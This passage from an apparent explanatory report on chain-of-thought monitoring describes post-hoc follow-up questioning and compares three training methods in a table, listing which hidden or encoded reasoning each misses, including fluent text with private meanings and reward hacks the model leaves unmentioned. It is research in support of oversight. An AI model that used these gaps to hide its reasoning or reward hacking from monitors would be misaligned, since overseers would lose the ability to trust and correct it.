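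Developers can also question a model after it has answered, which requires no change to training and uses extra computing power only for the responses that an overseer wants to examine. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote in reply. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The results are preliminary, and the follow-up answers alone helped less than the reasoning behind them did.

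OpenAI has released datasets and code from its evaluations, which other developers could use to measure the tax on their own models. No comparable estimate exists for the likelihood penalty. To produce one, a developer would need to train the same model with and without the penalty, then compare accuracy, legibility and monitorability.

### The three methods compared

The costs in this table come from different models and tasks, so they indicate what researchers have measured and do not rank the methods.

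| | Likelihood penalty | Language-consistency reward | Paraphrase check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | Text that the pre-RL model finds improbable, such as stray symbols | Switches into another language | Reasoning that depends on exact wording |
| Misses | Private meanings in fluent text, missing steps, hacks that go unmentioned | Nonsense in the target language, missing steps, hacks that go unmentioned | Gibberish that the model ignores, content carried by the choice of ideas, hacks that go unmentioned |
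| Cost in accuracy | Unmeasured; the related KL penalty cost about 2 points in one small study | A slight loss on coding in one comparison; 1.3 to 4.1 points for reasoning in the reader's language instead of English | None when used only as a test; sometimes a moderate loss when an untrained model has to work from reworded text |
| Cost in computing | One pass of a frozen model over each chain of thought | Almost none | A second model rewrites the text, and the policy continues from it |
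| Main side effect | Can discourage the model from mentioning a hack | Can favour a language in which the model reasons less well | Can mistake paraphrasing errors for hidden content |
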